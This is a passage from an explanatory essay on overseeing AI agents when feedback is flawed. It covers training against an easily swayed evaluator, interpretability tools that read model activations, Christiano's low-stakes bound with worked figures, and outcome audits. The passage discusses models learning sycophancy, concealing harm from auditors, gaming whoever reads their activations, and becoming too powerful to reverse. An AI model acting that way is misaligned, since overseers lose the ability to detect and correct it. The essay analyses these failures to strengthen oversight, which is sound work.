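*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) tried to get better behaviour out of flawed feedback. During training, the researchers told the model how easily the evaluator was swayed. They then asked it to work for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. On simple sums, where the training reward favoured agreeing with the user, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. But three of the nine runs showed little benefit. A similar method for foresight would train a model with evaluators who look a month or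 a year ahead, then ask it for work that would satisfy one who looks ten years ahead. The paper didn't test anything like this.

Other researchers look inside the network. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes models that answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. These oracles could recover a secret word from a model that had learned to hint at it without stating it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into readable text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. AI agents with this tool did better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary, warns that the translated text can contain false claims, and that rewarding a model for harmless-looking activations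 would encourage it to satisfy whoever reads them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the 2021 report, is pursuing a more ambitious approach. It plans to find explanations of how networks produce their behaviour and use them to detect misalignment, as its executive director describes in *Returning to ARC*.

If one of these methods worked completely, an evaluator could ask what the agent expects a plan to do before approving it. That would help with misleading presentations and hidden errors, and with gradual harm if the agent can foresee where the steps lead. It wouldn't help with a consequence that the agent doesn't foresee either, such as ozone loss.

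### When mistakes are affordable

Evaluators don't need perfect foresight if their mistakes do little harm and they find out in time. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so developers can keep collecting data and retraining before anything irreversible happens.

He makes this precise with three quantities. The most that one decision can cost is ρ, the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up is k, and the total number of decisions is T. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to roughly

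ρ × k × √T

Suppose a decision can cost at most £100 and training catches up after 10 decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, the loss over 10,000 decisions is at most £100 × 10 × 100 = £100,000, or £10 per decision. Over a million decisions, the loss is at most £1 per decision. The average falls because the system makes most of its mistakes early and then learns from them.

Irreversible harm breaks this guarantee by raising ρ, since later good decisions can't make up for the damage. An agent that can destroy the hospital's only copy of its patient records is never in a low-stakes situation. Delayed evidence in effect raises k. If the evidence arrives only after 10,000 further decisions, the bound for a million decisions is £1,000 per decision. No decision can cost more than £100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

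The formula also depends on the quality of the feedback. Christiano's argument starts by assuming a perfect measure of how good each decision was, though he acknowledges that nobody has one, partly because some facts become known only years later. He would settle for decisions as good as a well-behaved system could make with what it knows at the time. If evaluators keep overrating the same action, each round of retraining repeats the mistake. A low-stakes setting gives them time to correct an error, but only if they notice it.

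Christiano points out that even a world with slow, careful institutions could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. One commenter has since argued that existing techniques largely solve the low-stakes problem. That may be true for work that people can judge soon after it is done, such as booking a table, but the hospital bed example shows why small stakes at each step aren't enough.

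Many small decisions can also add up to an irreversible change. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. Nobody would notice the effect of adding one more, but eventually people would depend on these systems, which would be powerful enough to stop anyone from reversing the change.

### Checking outcomes without training on them

Developers could keep outcomes out of training but still check what happened after a sample of past decisions, and compare those results with the approval each decision received. None of the researchers discussed above proposes such an audit as a safeguard for approval training, so the idea is an inference from their arguments.

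An audit would catch several of the failures described here. An auditor who logs into the server would find that the software isn't installed. One who compares the hospital with its state three years ago would see the missing beds. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a comparison with the correct answers revealed the growing gap between approval and accuracy.

Rare disasters are much harder to catch. If one decision in 1,000 leads to a disaster, auditors need to examine about 3,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing one that did. They will also miss any harm that occurs after the audit, and any that the agent has hidden from both them and the evaluator. They can't easily see what the hospital lost by rejecting a better plan, because that plan has no outcome to inspect. If the harm is irreversible, the audit can only prevent future cases.

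The developers' response to a bad audit also matters. If they simply stop using the agent, it has learned nothing from the outcomes. More likely, they will change the evaluator's instructions, train a new agent and audit again, which selects agents by their outcomes even though no agent is rewarded for them. Suppose each redesign has a 10% chance of fixing the problem, a 5% chance of producing an agent whose harm the audit can't detect, and an 85% chance of failing the audit again. Developers who keep going until an agent passes have a one in three chance of ending up with the harmful kind.

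This selection is much weaker than ordinary training. A pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, so ten audits provide at most ten bits, while a training run can use millions of scores. The selection becomes stronger if developers automate the process and try thousands of designs. Christiano expects something like this in *What failure looks like*. At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and fix it, but as the system gets more complicated, they come to rely on trial and error against something easy to measure to find the fixes too.

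Developers can reduce the problem by finding out why an audit failed before they change anything. If the manager approved the cuts because she compared each month only with the last, showing her the figures from three years ago addresses the cause. Trying new instructions until the audit looks better might only move the cuts to something the auditors don't count. Developers could also reserve some outcomes for a final check, such as how well the hospital handles an unannounced emergency drill. But if the agent fails that check and they redesign the agent again, they will need a new check.
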